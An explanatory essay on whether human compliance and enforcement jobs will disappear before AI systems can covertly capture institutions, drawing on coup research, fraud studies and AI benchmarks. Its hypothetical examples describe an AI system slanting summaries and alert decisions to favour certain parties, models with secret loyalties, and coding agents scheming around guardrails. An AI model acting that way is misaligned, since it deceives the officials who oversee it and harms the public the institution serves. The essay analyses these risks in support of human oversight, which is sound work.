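# Whether Compliance and Enforcement Jobs Will Be Automated Before AI Can Covertly Capture Institutions

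## What is being timed, and why people in these jobs matter

People in compliance and enforcement jobs check whether an institution or the parties it deals with are following the rules. Auditors compare accounts with receipts, compliance officers review a company's conduct against the law, inspectors visit sites, and clerks and caseworkers read the files behind an agency's decisions. They can also stop wrongdoing inside their own institution, because they see the evidence or because an action needs their approval. AI systems are taking over parts of this work and growing more capable. Some researchers worry that an AI system could eventually gain control over an institution's decisions without anyone in charge noticing. If that happens while people still do the checking, one of them may catch it.

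In a hypothetical agency that licenses chemical plants, an AI system reads the applications and inspection reports, writes a one-page summary of each file and recommends a decision. Officials work from the summaries. The system starts omitting problems, and a plant that failed a pressure test keeps its licence because the summary doesn't mention the test. A clerk who files the original reports happens to compare that plant's report with the summary and notices the omission. She checks more files and finds that the omissions all favour plants belonging to the same two owners. She can ask her supervisor, go to the agency's inspector general (its internal watchdog), or refuse to stamp the next renewal. If the agency had stopped employing people to handle the originals a year earlier, the officials would have received the same summaries with nothing to compare them with.

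### The terms

*Covert capture* means that an AI system gains lasting control over what an institution decides, without force and without those responsible knowing. The system does not need to hold any office. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) compares the danger to old imperial courts, where the secretariat came to govern because it controlled what people reported, where information went and how decisions were first drafted, while the emperor still performed the rituals. The licensing system is involved in all three. Covert capture requires a particular AI system to attempt it, unlike gradual disempowerment, which *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes as the slow loss of human influence through piecemeal adoption of AI.

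A *detector job* is one whose holder sees evidence of wrongdoing first-hand or must consent before an action can go ahead. The clerk's job meets both conditions, but her boss's may meet neither if he reads only summaries and nobody needs his signature.

She found a *warning sign*, which is an observable event that is more likely if an AI system is attempting capture than if it is not. A single missing test is a weak warning sign, because AI systems make many accidental mistakes when they summarise. Omissions that all help the same owners are a much stronger one, because accidental omissions would mostly not favour the same people.

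The *capability date* is the date from which some AI system could covertly capture a given institution if it tried. The *exit date* is the date after which no person in a detector job sees the original evidence or has to consent, whether AI has taken over the work or nobody has. The *window* is the time from the capability date to the exit date, and there is no window if the exit date comes first. To use invented numbers, if an AI system could capture the licensing agency from 2029, and the last person with access to the original reports or a say over licences left in 2032, the window would be three years.

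The capability date excludes *propensity*, which is how likely an AI system is to attempt something it is able to do. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, makes this distinction in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025. He argues that a company might know its model is able to deceive it and still have good grounds for thinking the model won't, for example from studying the model's internals during training. However, *Scheming in the wild* (2026) reports that coding agents have schemed their way around guardrails meant to stop them deleting files, and that people lost important files as a result. These incidents are far less serious than lasting control of an agency, but they are reason not to assume that no system will ever try.

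### Human plotters and AI systems acting for themselves

The licensing system might be steering decisions to serve its own goals or those of a person who set it up to do so. In the first case the system is *misaligned*, meaning that its goals differ from what its developers or the agency intend. In the second it may have a *secret loyalty*, which *AI Integrity* (2026) describes as training that makes a model scheme persistently for an attacker's interests, in many kinds of situations and without any special trigger.

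A human leader may not need secrecy. Davidson points out in the AXRP interview that a head of state could openly insist that government AI should obey them. A company boss who wanted the same thing would have to hide the loyalty inside the model and worry that someone with a better test might find it five years later. An open power grab is not covert capture, but the same clerks, auditors and officials stand in the way of both, so the literature on human plotters is useful here.

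Compliance and enforcement staff would see different evidence depending on who is behind the capture. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) notes that traditional coups need many conspirators, and that human intermediaries and paper trails normally expose them. Staff facing a human plotter might therefore come across an order to skip a review, or a quiet change in whom the AI system answers to, and they can question whether the order is lawful and refuse it. An AI system acting for itself may issue no suspicious order, and it has no human accomplices who might give it away. Staff would have only its work to go on: summaries that depart from the originals, complaints that go nowhere, results that keep leaning the same way. Refusal is probably the main safeguard against a human plotter, whereas with an AI system somebody has to notice the problem first. If the model has a secret loyalty, agency staff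 would see the skewed summaries, but the orders that explain them would be at the company that trained it.

### Why rulers need other people

The main argument that such staff act as a check on power comes from Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published that April. Its subject is the seizure of whole countries by a small group or a single person. It runs roughly as follows:

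1. Nobody rules alone. Even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and a workforce.
2. These people can refuse an order, use their discretion in carrying it out, or tell outsiders about it. A leader has to keep enough of them on side, and that limits what the leader can do.
3. Sufficiently advanced AI will be able to do their work.
4. Leaders can arrange for that AI to be loyal to them, openly or in secret.
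5. Once loyal AI has replaced the people, the refusals and the leaks stop, and with them an important check on power.

There is decent historical support for the opening steps. Forethought cites the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when the US attorney general and his deputy left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. The next official in line did dismiss him, but the refusals made the order a public scandal. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, an article by O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) for the legal site Lawfare, lists other abuses that became public because employees spoke up, including the My Lai massacre and the torture at Abu Ghraib. It also explains that subordinates resist because the law protects employees who refuse to break it, because a later administration might prosecute those who went along, and because people bring their own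 moral commitments to work. The list includes only abuses that somebody exposed, so it shows that insiders can bring wrongdoing to light but not how often they do.

The check that human cooperation provides could also fail long before AI has replaced everybody. In the AXRP interview, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that a military coup succeeds when soldiers come to expect all the other soldiers to go along with it. Davidson infers that a plotter might need only a tenth of a force to be secretly loyal AI, provided the other nine tenths do nothing in a crisis. If he is right, one person who objects in public can also make a big difference, because others with the same doubts learn that they are not alone.

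The later steps are forecasts. Forethought says they depend on AI far more capable than what existed in early 2025, and on institutions such as governments and armies deploying it. It expects real pressure to make such systems follow the law, but fears that this pressure will weaken in a war or an emergency. O'Keefe and colleagues are more pessimistic. Unless the law requires otherwise, they expect government AI to be built to obey and keep secrets, so that it would neither resist nor leak.

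One reply is that developers can build AI that refuses to help concentrate power illegitimately. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, singles out a passage in *Claude's Constitution*, the document Anthropic uses to shape its Claude models. The passage tells Claude to refuse such requests, even from Anthropic, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Forethought recommends something similar, including AI systems that alert independent outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup. If this worked reliably, a leader who replaced the civil service with AI would still face refusals, and the argument's conclusion would no longer follow. But *Claude's Constitution* also says that training is difficult and that Claude may not always behave as the document describes. The reply is also of little use when the AI system that should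 object is itself covertly steering the institution.

Most of this also applies to an AI system acting for itself. Such a system still depends on other people, but in a different way. The licensing system needs officials to sign what it recommends and inspectors to act on it, but they don't have to be loyal to it as long as they don't notice what it is doing. The claim that AI can do the staff's work applies unchanged. The claim about leaders arranging for loyal AI is about human plotters, because a president or chief executive has the authority to replace staff and to decide whom the replacement obeys. An AI system has no such authority, so it would have to persuade managers to automate the clerk's job, or wait for them to do it for ordinary reasons like cost. The disappearance of the check also applies, perhaps with more force, because a human plotter needs replacements that will carry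 out unlawful orders, while an AI system only needs the clerk's replacement never to compare the summaries with the originals.

One danger can also lead to the other. Finnveden, in the Alignment Forum discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, observes that a plotter has to trust the AI to seize power and cannot easily use people to keep it under control, because most people would oppose the plan. Davidson says in the AXRP interview that a president who wrongly believes the AI is loyal would be making it easier for the AI to take over instead. A leader who eliminates the detector jobs to get rid of objectors also loses the people who might have warned him or her about the AI.

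People can lose these jobs for reasons other than AI. The same Lawfare article lists mass firings of inspectors general among the recent strains on American checks and balances. The exit date also counts jobs left vacant, because nobody is there to detect wrongdoing.

### Four stages of automation

Several arrangements fall between a clerk who reads everything and an AI system that runs the whole process, and the clerk's chances of catching anything vary a lot among them.

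At first, a person reads the file and AI assists by searching it or drafting a letter. Much of the US government has reached at least this stage. *AI Integrity* puts the share of federal employees who use AI daily at over 60 percent.

Next, AI sorts the cases. People still decide every case they open, but the AI system chooses which ones they open. Schneier on Security's *It’s Time to Worry About DOGE’s AI Plans* (2025) warns that whoever commands such systems could point a regulator at any company, or away from it, on a whim. That warning is about political leaders, but an AI system with its own goals could direct a regulator in the same way.

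In the next stage, AI decides with human sign-off, meaning that a person approves or rejects its decision. People may rarely reject one. In an early example, Reason (2016) reports that human raters working with automated evaluations made 1.4 million rating decisions in 2014 and overrode the software in fewer than 2 percent of them. This could mean that the software was nearly always right or that the raters had stopped checking carefully, and anyone relying on sign-off as a safeguard would need to know which.

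Finally, AI decides alone. Australia's automated system for reclaiming welfare payments came close to this, although it was simple software by today's standards and nobody suggests that it was scheming. According to *The Chancellor Trap*, the system's debt notices stood unless welfare recipients proved them wrong. Complaints that would have overwhelmed a human bureaucracy did not reach ministers in a form that led them to stop the system. Only a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, revealed the scale of the harm.

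The exit date can fall well before AI decides alone. Suppose the licensing system sorts inspection reports into those that need an official's attention and those it closes as routine, which nobody has to read or agree to close. The exit date has already passed for the routine reports, even if the agency still employs many officials, and an AI system trying to hide a failed pressure test would put it among them. A decision that takes effect unless somebody objects within a day also no longer needs anyone's consent. An agency may well pass the exit date for routine renewals years before it does so for prosecutions.

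If an official is free to withhold a signature, it still counts as consent and the exit date has not arrived. But an official who approves four hundred summaries a day without seeing the originals is unlikely to stop much. The *effective window* is the part of the window in which people in detector jobs still examine evidence, report what they find and are listened to, and it can be much shorter than the whole window.

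Institutions move through these stages later than the technology allows. The *adoption lag* is the time between AI being able to do a job and institutions letting it. O'Keefe and colleagues call government adoption of software famously slow and expect it to keep trailing the private sector. A long lag delays the exit date and keeps people in these jobs longer.

### The three possible orders

The definitions allow three orders, and nothing in them makes any one more likely than the others.

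- Capability first: some AI system becomes able to capture the institution while people still hold the detector jobs, so there is a window in which they might see a warning sign and act on it.
- Automation first: the people have gone before any AI system is able to capture the institution, so there is no window, and anything that notices an attempt will have to be something other than a person in a detector job.
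- Nearly together: the dates fall so close to each other that the window is very short, or that nobody can tell whether there is one.

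## Finding the jobs whose holders would notice or could refuse

An exit date can't be estimated until somebody has decided whose exit counts. So the first step is to list an institution's jobs and work out which of them are detector jobs. Titles are a poor guide, because a "head of compliance" may spend the day looking at dashboards while a clerk in the post room opens every complaint. It is better to ask what each person actually handled last month, and to mark the job for three functions:

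- *Seeing original evidence.* The person reads the documents, visits the site or talks to the people concerned, and doesn't depend on an AI system's account of them.
- *Reporting outside the chain of command.* If the person's manager is involved or won't listen, there is somebody else with power to act, such as a regulator or a board committee, whom the person can tell.
- *Blocking by refusing.* If the person says no, the action stops, and a manager can't just pass it to a more willing colleague.

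The ability to report often determines whether what a person saw reaches anyone who can act on it, though it doesn't by itself make a job a detector job.

### Who uncovers wrongdoing

There is no collection of cases in which an AI system captured an institution, so the nearest evidence is about fraud. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for fraud investigators, surveys its members every two years about cases they have worked on. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 frauds that people committed against their own employers. Tips exposed 43 percent of them, internal audit 15 percent and management review 13 percent. Employees supplied 55 percent of the tips, so employee tips exposed roughly a quarter of all the frauds, more than internal audit did. Half the frauds had run for at least 12 months before they were discovered. The median was 23 months when the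 culprit was an owner or executive, compared with 8 months for ordinary staff.

The other main study, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009), covers much bigger cases. It examines 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004, using about 800 news articles on each to identify who first exposed it. Employees or outsiders, rather than the company's management or board, exposed 152 of them. Of those 152, employees exposed 17 percent, short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) 14.5 percent, and the media and industry regulators 13 percent each. Auditors exposed 10.5 percent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator most clearly responsible for catching such fraud, exposed 7 percent.

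Both studies include only frauds that were discovered, so they show who caught those frauds but not how good any of these people are at catching fraud. ACFE's cases are probably closer to covert capture, because the institution is the victim and its leaders mostly don't know about the fraud, whereas in the corporate cases the leaders were often doing the deceiving.

Dyck and colleagues think access to information explains much of the pattern. Employees and industry regulators learn relevant facts through their normal work, whereas a short seller has to search for them. They estimate that access to inside information made a potential detector 15 percentage points more likely to expose a fraud, although the effect disappeared when they gave more weight to the most costly cases. A list of jobs limited to the compliance department would leave out one employee they describe, who discovered misconduct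 by management while trying to maintain safety standards.

Seeing evidence of fraud is often not enough to make someone report it. Among employees who blew the whistle under their own names, 82 percent said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly as a result. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15 percent of auditors who didn't expose a client's fraud. Financial rewards seem to encourage reporting. In health care, where US law can give a whistleblower 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries.

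This is why the reporting function needs to be marked separately. Among whistleblowers who told someone inside the organisation instead of using a hotline, ACFE found that 32 percent went first to their direct supervisor, which doesn't help if the supervisor is the person they need to report. Organisations with a formal reporting channel discovered frauds after a median of 11 months, compared with 17 months for those without one. The channel may not explain the whole difference, because well-run organisations are more likely to have one.

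How likely a job's holders are to notice wrongdoing, or how able they are to refuse, can also change without anyone being hired or fired. After a 2002 auditing standard gave US auditors more responsibility for finding fraud, the share of fraud cases they exposed rose from 6 to 24 percent. The Enron and WorldCom scandals had also just given every auditor reason to look harder, so the standard may not explain the whole increase.

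### What carries over from fraud to an AI system

Accidental discovery carries over best to AI systems. Someone who handles originals for ordinary reasons can notice that they don't match what the system reported, as the licensing clerk did, without suspecting anything beforehand. Complaints from outside should carry over as well. Customers and suppliers provided nearly a third of the tips in ACFE's cases, and a business has as much reason to complain when an AI system wrongly refuses it a licence as when a corrupt official does. Fear of retaliation probably carries over in a milder form, since an employee who reports software embarrasses whoever bought it but doesn't directly accuse the boss.

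Much of what gives human fraudsters away has no equivalent in an AI system. According to ACFE, 84 percent of them showed at least one behavioural warning sign. These signs include being unusually close to a supplier and refusing to take holidays, the second of which can't apply to an AI system. Most frauds also leave a discrepancy in the accounts that somebody may eventually try to reconcile, but no money goes missing when an AI system steers a regulator into inspecting the wrong plants. ACFE also found that 39 percent of the fraudsters created false paper documents. An AI system that writes the summaries and maintains the electronic files may not need to forge anything, which makes originals stored where it can't reach them more valuable.

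In ACFE's figures, the median fraud lasted 12 months whether one person, two people or a larger group carried it out. This suggests that accomplices are not usually the ones who expose a fraud, so not needing accomplices who could talk may help AI systems avoid detection less than one might expect. This is weak evidence, because the figures leave out conspiracies that were never discovered.

The studies are useful for choosing jobs, and they point to people who handle raw material every day and have somebody safe to tell. But their percentages shouldn't be applied to AI, for example to claim that a tip has a 43 percent chance of exposing an AI system or that an institution has a year to find out.

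### What refusal achieved in South Korea

The best recent evidence on refusal comes from the night of 3 December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers and police to the National Assembly. The constitution requires martial law to end if a majority in parliament demands it (Fortune, 2024). The outcome depended on whether enough members could get into the building and vote before the troops removed them. At about 1:02 a.m., 190 members voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon's cabinet lifted it a few hours later.

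The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, and Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025) gives its verdict in English. The court found that Yoon had told the army's special forces to break down the doors and drag out the people inside before there was a quorum. The police sealed off the grounds, so some members had to climb walls and others never got in. But the court concluded that parliament could vote so quickly only because the public resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their duties passively.

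Some of that passivity was deliberate. Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces, told parliament that he had asked his field commanders about firing warning shots or cutting off the electricity, and that he agreed when they said no, according to Asia Business Daily's *Phone Call Revealed at National Defense Committee*. OPB's *After trying to impose martial law, South Korea's president faces an impeachment* (2024) quotes him saying that he never passed on the order to remove lawmakers. Both accounts are his own, and he had strong reason to stress his reluctance when he gave them.

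It can be hard to tell whether someone refused an order, as the case of Colonel Cho Sung-hyun shows. He told troops on their way to the Assembly not to cross Seogang Bridge, and the constitutional law blog I-CONnect counted him among the hidden heroes of the night. Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge* reports that a special prosecutor indicted him in 2026 for taking part in the insurrection and said that his conduct could not be seen as a refusal. According to Herald Business' *Cho Seong-hyeon faces insurrection charges for relaying order to deploy troops*, the prosecutor's evidence is that he told the units waiting at the bridge to leave their guns in the vehicles and take batons. The indictment does not prove the charge, but it means that whether the bridge order was a refusal is in dispute.

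Other delays may have had nothing to do with conscience. Kang and Kim (2026), in *On the day martial law was declared*, reconstructed the night from helicopter radio traffic. The first helicopters circled for 12 minutes waiting for clearance to enter Seoul's airspace. They later went back for more soldiers, who were slow to board, and landed at the Assembly again at 1:14, about 12 minutes after the vote. Without the first wait, and if everything else had taken as long as it did, the reinforcements would have arrived at about the time of the vote. A few dozen more soldiers might have made no difference, since those already there hadn't stopped the vote. According to a lawmaker's account in Asia Business Daily, two airborne brigades also arrived 48 minutes late because of poor preparation.

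A job whose holder can block something is worth most when somebody else can use the time it gains. In January 2026 a Seoul court convicted the former prime minister, Han Duck-soo, of playing a key role in the insurrection. Asia Business Daily's *Yoon Suk-yeol's 12·3 Rebellion Was a Palace Coup* reports that the judges credited the unarmed citizens who defended the Assembly, then the politicians who got inside quickly, and then the soldiers and police who resisted or only went through the motions. An appeals court has since replaced that judgment and cut Han's sentence from 23 years to 15, but it still found him guilty, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court cuts ex-PM's sentence to 15 years, but upholds insurrection conviction* (2026). The Assembly's vote obliged Yoon to back down, and the soldiers' reluctance gave parliament time to hold it. Without a parliament able to act, slow soldiers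 would only have postponed the outcome.

A job should be marked for blocking only if the action would really stop without its holder, whatever the rules say. The proclamation legally needed the signatures of the prime minister and the relevant ministers, but the Constitutional Court found that they hadn't signed, and Yoon went ahead anyway. The helicopters, however, did wait for clearance.

Unlike anyone facing covert capture, the soldiers didn't have to discover what was happening before deciding what to do about it, because the president had announced martial law on television.

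### Whether officials should be able to resist

In calmer times, officials resist mostly by being slow and hard to supervise. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) argues that this has limited American presidents more than the constitution has. A president nominally commands nearly 3 million employees and can't know what most of them are doing. Employees can delay an instruction or misread it, or never learn what the president wanted. Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department, thinks AI can remove this limit without a dramatic technical advance. An administration could train a model on the president's speeches and orders, then have it check every memo and recommendation against what the president would probably want, even on matters as minor as the labelling of organic food.

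On this account, the check can disappear without anyone losing a job. That differs from Forethought's argument, in which loyal AI replaces the staff, and the difference matters for the marks. Suppose an official still reads the original files and signs, but an AI system screens every draft and flags the ones that depart from the approved line. The job has kept its functions on paper, but it has kept them in practice only if the official can still refuse or report something without interference from the system or whoever runs it. Such a system would also be an excellent position from which to capture an agency, since it would influence every decision and officials would expect it to.

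Rozenshtein's account of how this would work seems plausible, but his evidence that it is close is weaker, so the timing is uncertain. His main example is that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, used a language model to sort federal employees' replies to an email. That is monitoring, which is still far from controlling what officials decide. In May 2026, O'Keefe and colleagues, including Rozenshtein, wrote that the most advanced AI had not yet transformed how the executive branch works.

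Michael Livermore, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues in The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* that a liberal democracy needs officials who disagree with one another, talk back to their superiors and stall decisions they oppose. This resistance, he says, protects people from hasty or tyrannical uses of power. He thinks better algorithms don't solve the problem of losing it and may make the problem worse, because they make removing the officials more tempting. He also thinks keeping a person in the process is not enough, because workers who sit alone in cubicles and click "approve" have only formal control. Isolation seems to weaken detection as well as refusal. A clerk who finds one odd summary will probably assume it is an error, but may reconsider if a colleague has found three.

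One objection is that unelected officials also obstruct lawful policies. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that reasonable people disagree about how far bureaucratic friction is a proper check on a president. Officials can be captured too. Livermore concedes that an official who steers a contract to a relative is simply corrupt, and that a country with serious corruption may do better to let an algorithm choose its suppliers, as Albania has decided to do. Rozenshtein warns that inspectors general may come under the influence of the agencies they oversee.

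South Korea also provides evidence for this side. Human police sealed off the Assembly, and in February 2026 a court sentenced the former national police chief to 12 years in prison, according to Korean Law Demystified's *Former President Yoon Suk-yeol Sentenced to Life Imprisonment for Leading Insurrection* (2026). People who can refuse unlawful orders can also refuse lawful ones. A month after martial law ended, investigators went to arrest Yoon but gave up after a standoff with his security team, as Fortune (2025) reported. The Supreme Court has since upheld a seven-year sentence against him, in part for using those guards to resist arrest illegally, according to ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026).

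The objection applies strongly to giving many officials the power to block decisions, but much less to letting them see and report evidence. An inspector who reads the original test results and can take them to a watchdog doesn't block an elected government from acting, although leaks can sometimes defeat a lawful policy. An institution worried about obstruction could therefore let many people see evidence but only a few block decisions, and require those few to give written reasons that a court or board can review. The risk that officials themselves will be captured is a reason to have more than one, answering to different bosses.

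### An example bank

Suppose a bank's software raises 30,000 alerts a month about payments that might be money laundering. The bank's 100 analysts open the payment records and customer documents behind each alert, then either close it or pass it on. They pass on about 300 a month to five investigators, who write up the serious cases for a reporting officer. The officer decides whether to report a customer to the authorities. Four internal auditors pick 200 closed alerts at random each month and check them against the original records. The numbers and the bank's rules are invented.

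| Job | People | Sees original evidence | Can report outside the chain of command | Can block by refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 100 | Yes, for every alert | Weakly: the head of compliance, who is also their boss, runs the staff hotline | No: a manager can give the alert to another analyst |
| Investigator | 5 | Yes, for alerts that analysts pass on | Weakly, for the same reason | No |
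| Reporting officer | 1 | Rarely: works from the investigators' write-ups | Yes, directly to the authorities | Yes: no case is reported or dropped without a signature |
| Internal auditor | 4 | Yes, for a random sample | Yes, to the board's audit committee | No |

No job has all three marks. The analysts see nearly everything but can do little on their own, and the reporting officer, who can do a great deal, sees very little first-hand. The bank could cheaply give 105 people a proper way to report by having the audit committee run the hotline. A real list would also include staff outside this department, such as those who handle customer complaints.

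Suppose an AI system that advises on alerts starts protecting a group of customers by recommending that the bank close 30 alerts a month that should be pursued. If the analysts still have their jobs, a person looks at the records behind all 30. The auditors' random sample would include one about every five months, and the auditor who got it would still have to realise that it wasn't an ordinary mistake.

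If the AI system took over all the analysts' work, the exit date would not have arrived, because the investigators and auditors would still open original records and the reporting officer would still have to sign. But people would examine the records for only about 500 alerts a month, down from 30,000, and the AI system would have chosen 300 of those.

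## Estimating when company compliance work passes to AI

At the example bank, only the 100 analysts open the records behind every alert, so the most important date to estimate is when they stop doing so. Three kinds of evidence can help, and people often mistake one for another. *Ability* is whether AI can do the work. *Exposure* is an estimate of the share of a job's tasks that AI could take over. *Deployment* is the work banks have actually given to AI. The date depends directly on deployment, while ability and exposure help indicate where deployment is heading.

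### One alert, from payment to report

Suppose a café's account receives nine cash deposits in a fortnight, each slightly too small to trigger extra checks, and then sends most of the money abroad. In 2026 software, AI agents (systems that carry out several steps on their own) and people would divide the work roughly like this:

1. *Raising the alert: software.* A monitoring program compares payments with a set of rules, or with the customer's usual pattern, and flags the café. Banks automated this step long before language models existed.
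2. *Gathering background: software and some AI agents.* The bank needs the café's account history, its ownership documents and any news about its owner. The news search is tedious, because a keyword search on a common name returns a lot of other people. Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026), in *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance*, describe an agent that searches the web, reads what it finds and gives each person a risk score. It could tell people on sanctions lists and watchlists from people with clean names, which is probably easier than telling a café owner from a convicted namesake.
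3. *Closing the alert or passing it on: people, sometimes with AI advice.* An analyst opens the records and decides. She might know that the town had a festival that fortnight, or notice from the card payments that the café was shut. Researchers are working on this step too: *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) pairs a language model with a search for supporting evidence.
4. *Investigating: people, with AI agents in tests.* *AMLBench* (2026) tests agents on real cases of laundered cryptocurrency. The model gets some starting clues and a time window, chooses a query, reads the transactions that come back and chooses the next query, until it submits a finding. Blockchains are public, so an agent can follow the money from one account to the next. An investigator at a bank usually loses sight of a payment once it reaches another bank.
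5. *Drafting the suspicious activity report: people and language models.* This is the document a bank sends to the authorities. Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Investigator AI*, present a team of agents that identify the type of crime, collect outside information, write the report and check it against the rules. They say it works faster and more accurately than traditional methods, and that it leaves compliance staff free for analysis.
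6. *Signing: a person.* The reporting officer reads the write-up and decides whether to send it.

Developers have built, or are trying to build, AI agents for every step between flagging a case and signing off on it, but few banks rely on them yet. The Financial Services Skills Commission, a British industry body, interviewed firms between November 2025 and January 2026 for *A Workforce Transformed* (2026), its first report to the UK Treasury. The report found that language models were already helping to analyse the written parts of money-laundering and identity checks, but most firms were still experimenting with agents because they were unsure how to govern them and who would be accountable.

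### Whether AI can do the work

The best-known test of AI on professional work is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers 44 occupations from the nine largest sectors of the US economy, chosen in each sector for having the highest total pay among occupations done mostly on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, each with a request, usually some reference files, and a document or spreadsheet to produce. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared unlabeled work by an AI and a human expert, and said which was better or called it a tie. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

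OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) covers compliance officers, accountants and auditors, and first-line supervisors of police and detectives. Patwardhan and colleagues plot a result for each occupation but don't discuss compliance officers separately. Even an exact figure would be limited evidence about company compliance work, because the human graders covered only five tasks per occupation. OpenAI also counts compliance officers under government rather than finance, so those five tasks may be nothing like reviewing a bank's alerts.

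The overall scores have risen quickly. In September 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6 percent of comparisons. A later conference poster for *GDPval* reports roughly 74 percent for the top model, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, from April 2026, reports 84.9 percent for that model. More recent rankings compare models only with each other. In Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, which uses the same tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with a rating of 1866, against 1730 for Claude Opus 5, released two months earlier. On the usual scale for such ratings, that gap means graders would prefer the newer model's work about 69 percent of the time. In *What do economic value benchmarks tell us*, the research group Epoch AI compares GDPval with two other tests of professional work and judges it the closest of the three to saturation, where the top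 models' scores have no room left to rise.

GDPval does not show that AI can do 85 percent of a compliance officer's job. Each task comes with its full context and ends after one attempt. When Patwardhan and colleagues left out details such as where in the files to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. GDPval also excludes tasks that involve personal information, a company's own software or talking to other people, and such tasks make up most of an alert analyst's day. Rare errors could also matter a great deal. Graders judged about 3 percent of GPT-5's losing answers catastrophic, a category that includes advising someone to commit fraud.

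However, an alert is a small task. Each analyst at the example bank handles 300 a month, or about one every half hour, and the models in GDPval did best on tasks of under two hours. Models have also improved a lot since GPT-5. We can reasonably assume that by the end of 2026 the best of them can handle most first-level alerts if a bank gives them the records an analyst would see. Connecting them to those records and trusting the results are separate problems.

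### Where the 42 percent comes from

According to *How AI is changing financial services compliance*, an article on the jobs site eFinancialCareers, the Skills Commission said that AI agents could automate 27 percent of regulatory compliance functions and 42 percent of compliance monitoring. Both numbers appear in *A Workforce Transformed*, but with narrower meanings.

The figures come from a chart of 20 groups of tasks. "Compliance and performance monitoring" scores 42 percent and "service delivery and regulatory compliance" scores 27 percent. The article leaves out a third group, "regulatory standards and compliance", which scores 24 percent. The Skills Commission describes the scores as the potential to automate existing tasks with technology available today, so they aren't specific to AI agents.

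The consultancy KPMG used its own AI system to score the ten largest occupations in each of banking, insurance, and asset and wealth management. An AI agent listed each occupation's tasks, software and people sorted them into the 20 groups, and KPMG's AI models estimated how far each task could be automated. KPMG multiplied each estimate by the task's share of the job and added these up. Suppose a clerk spends half her time on filing and half on phone calls. If the models rate filing at 60 percent and phone calls at 10 percent, her job scores 35 percent.

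The 42 percent is therefore one AI system's estimate of what AI can do, from a firm that advises companies on adopting it. The Skills Commission itself calls the analysis indicative and warns of possible bias in the models and data. The choice of occupations is a bigger problem for estimating when compliance work will pass to AI. The ten largest in banking include financial managers, bank clerks and programmers, but no compliance occupation. The closest match anywhere in the sample is "quality assurance and regulatory professionals", tenth on the list for asset and wealth management, so the figure mostly reflects compliance-like tasks in other occupations.

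An average also doesn't show whether AI has taken over the one task that matters here, which is reading the records. Suppose AI takes over 35 percent of an analyst's work, and that share consists of opening and reading the records. She would still have a job, but she would no longer see any original evidence. The score could be the same if AI took over the form-filling instead, and she would still read everything.

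Other estimates vary widely depending on what they measure. The Skills Commission cites a 2023 study in which 32 to 39 percent of the work in banking, insurance and capital markets had high potential for full automation. It also cites March 2026 research by Anthropic that put the theoretical exposure of finance occupations above 90 percent, while actual use had barely reached a third of its eventual level. None of these estimates includes a timeline, so they aren't enough on their own to predict when compliance work will pass to AI.

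### What banks have handed over

Surveys show that far more firms are trying out AI than using it routinely. A 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's main financial regulator, found that 75 percent of 118 firms used AI in some form, and the Skills Commission thinks the share is now close to 100 percent. But in a March 2025 survey the Commission also cites, 83 percent of firms were trying out generative AI and only 8 percent had extended it across the business.

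Fraud detection is the most common use of AI in risk and compliance work, with 58 percent of firms at the pilot stage or beyond, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*. AI agents are further behind. In *An eye on AI in financial services*, the law firm Burges Salmon reports from a global survey that about 21 percent of financial firms had taken agents past the pilot stage. Burges Salmon thinks most of those are young technology companies rather than traditional banks.

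These surveys count the firms that use AI rather than the alerts it handles, so a bank that lets an agent handle one alert in a hundred is counted the same as a bank that has stopped employing analysts. Fraud detection is also a different job from money-laundering checks, although the two often share software. A customer whose card is stolen complains within days, so the bank soon learns whether its system was right. Banks don't get this feedback on money laundering, because a customer who is laundering money has no reason to complain.

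Vendors describe a much faster change. RegTech Analyst's *AI agents become the new standard in FCC* reports that WorkFusion, which sells AI agents for this kind of work, says they are now embedded across financial institutions and are changing how those institutions staff their teams. That may overstate how widespread the change is, since WorkFusion profits when banks believe their competitors have already bought. Research by another vendor, Smarsh, suggests that people thoroughly review fewer than half of the compliance documents AI writes, according to the trade site FF News. Smarsh sells monitoring tools and gains from making firms nervous, but if the figure is even roughly right, some people who are nominally checking AI's work have already stopped reading it properly.

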